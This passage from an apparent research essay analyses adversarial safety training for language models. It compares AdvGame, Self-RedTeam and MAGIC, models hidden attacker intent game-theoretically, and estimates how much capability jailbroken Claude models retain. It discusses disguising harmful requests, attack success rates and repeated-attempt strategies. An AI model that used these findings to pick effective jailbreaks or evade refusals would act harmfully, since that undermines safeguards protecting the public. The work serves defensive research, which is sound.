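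The version of AdvGame in the fifth row is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It keeps the swapped rewards and the separate models, but the judge scores each answer alone and the algorithm resembles Self-RedTeam's. On HarmBench it is only 1.9 points better than Self-RedTeam. It does much better against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 15.0% of the time against this version, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against the full AdvGame. Either the rewards or the separate models could have caused the improvement over Self-RedTeam.

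MAGIC also trains separate models but keeps an almost zero-sum reward. Wen and colleagues report that it cut the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench from 36.3% to 5.5%, a reduction of 85%. AdvGame achieved the same percentage reduction, from 31.6% to 4.7%. An almost zero-sum reward can therefore produce a reduction this large on prepared attacks. MAGIC did worse against the adaptive attack, lowering the success rate only from 44% to 25%.

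These comparisons are rough because the two papers used different judges and testing software, and MAGIC's attacker was first trained on worked examples of attacks. They suggest that most of AdvGame's advantage on prepared attacks comes from the judge, the algorithm and the use of separate models. It is still unknown how much the swapped rewards help against adaptive attacks.

### When the defender cannot see the intent

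Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. For each prompt a, they solve for the defender's best answers:

c*(y | s, a) is proportional to c₀(y | a) · exp(U_D(s, a, y)/β).

Here c₀ is the original model, and β sets the penalty for departing from it. The better an answer scores, the more its probability rises. The solution does not depend on how often the attacker sends each prompt, so the attacker's reward does not affect it. The attacker then has a single best strategy against this defender.

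But this defender knows the original request s, and therefore whether it was harmful, while the model in training sees only a. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that the trained model has to infer the intent from the prompt. Disguising a harmful request can work only when the model fails to infer that intent.

Without s, the defender can only maximise its average reward over all the requests that might lie behind the prompt:

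c*(y | a) is proportional to c₀(y | a) · exp( E[U_D(s, a, y) | a]/β ).

This average depends on how often the attacker turns harmful and harmless requests into the same prompt, which depends on the attacker's reward. So the reward matters again, even when the defender always gives its best response.

Suppose, for example, a certain wording suits both harmful and harmless requests, and the judge would accept a careful answer to it as safe. If a share h of the requests with this wording are harmful, then under MAGIC's rewards the defender's average reward is 1.5h + 0.5(1 − h) if it refuses and 0.5h + 1.5(1 − h) if it answers. It should answer if h is below 1/2.

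Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 harmful requests arrive in this wording. If the attacker earns nothing for over-refusal, it leaves the harmless requests alone, and 50 of them happen to arrive in the same wording. Then h is 80%, and the defender learns to refuse. If the attacker also earns a reward for over-refusal, it might put 300 harmless requests into this wording. With the same 200 harmful requests, h is then 40%, and the defender learns to answer.

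Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. A defender trained only on plain harmful requests answered just 50% of disguised harmless ones. Training against a fixed attacker that disguised both kinds of request raised this to 92%, and letting the attacker learn raised it to 97%. However, the defender trained against the learning attacker gave more harmful answers on WildJailbreak, 20% compared with 13% for either alternative. In these tests, the learning attacker mainly helped the defender avoid refusing harmless requests.

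Hidden intent also weakens the argument for a unique equilibrium. The defender's best answers now depend on the attacker's strategy, which in turn depends on those answers, so the two problems can no longer be solved one after the other. With swapped rewards, several equilibria could exist with different values. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so a zero-sum reward would prevent this, apart from the effect of the penalties for unlikely text.

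The safety theorem in *MAGIC* still holds when the asker's intent is hidden, but only because its rewards count an answer as safe or harmful regardless of who asked for it. Some information is useful to both a pest controller and a poisoner. If the judge labels it safe, giving it to either of them is consistent with the theorem.

### What the attacker obtains

A common way to test a defence is to count how often the model fails to refuse. This would count a defender's deflection as a successful attack, and might count gibberish as one, even when the attacker got nothing it wanted from the answer. Paulus and colleagues therefore changed their test suite to have the judge assess harmfulness instead.

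Even a harmful answer may be of little use. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) shows that attacks which get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks) often make its answers worse. This is hard to measure on dangerous questions because somebody would have to check the answers, so the paper uses models trained to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. To succeed, an attack has to get past the refusal and still produce the right answer.

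If Q(a) is the fraction of the model's usefulness that survives the attack, the attacker's expected gain becomes

(1 − π(a)) · Q(a) · G(a).

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much accuracy Anthropic's Claude models lose under 28 jailbreak attacks, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. A developer who relies on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse will therefore have less protection as models improve.

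The attacks also differed greatly in both factors of the formula. The strongest attack got past Anthropic's filters 92–100% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%, so the attacker kept at least 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%, of the full gain. Some elaborate disguises got past the filters 52–92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third, so the attacker kept only 35–61% of the gain. On a test that counted only evasion, the best of these disguises would score almost as high as the strongest attack. The products are approximate because Zhu and colleagues measured evasion and accuracy on different questions.

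Multiple-choice tests probably understate the loss. On questions with four options, a model that had lost all its ability would still get about 25% right by guessing. If it normally scored 80%, the measured loss would be 69% of its original score rather than 100%.

Longer tasks can magnify a small loss. If an attack made each of ten necessary steps 7.7% less likely to succeed, the whole task would be about 55% less likely to succeed. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% on an agentic task performed by a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. For an attacker who needs finished work, task completion is a better measure than the quality of single answers.

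These measures describe the attacker's gain more precisely but leave out what the attacker uses up to get it. When Paulus and colleagues tested their attacker, they gave it ten attempts at each request and counted a success if any worked. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the ten would succeed 40% of the time. A provider that closed the account after three failures would reduce this to 14%, unless the attacker could easily open another.
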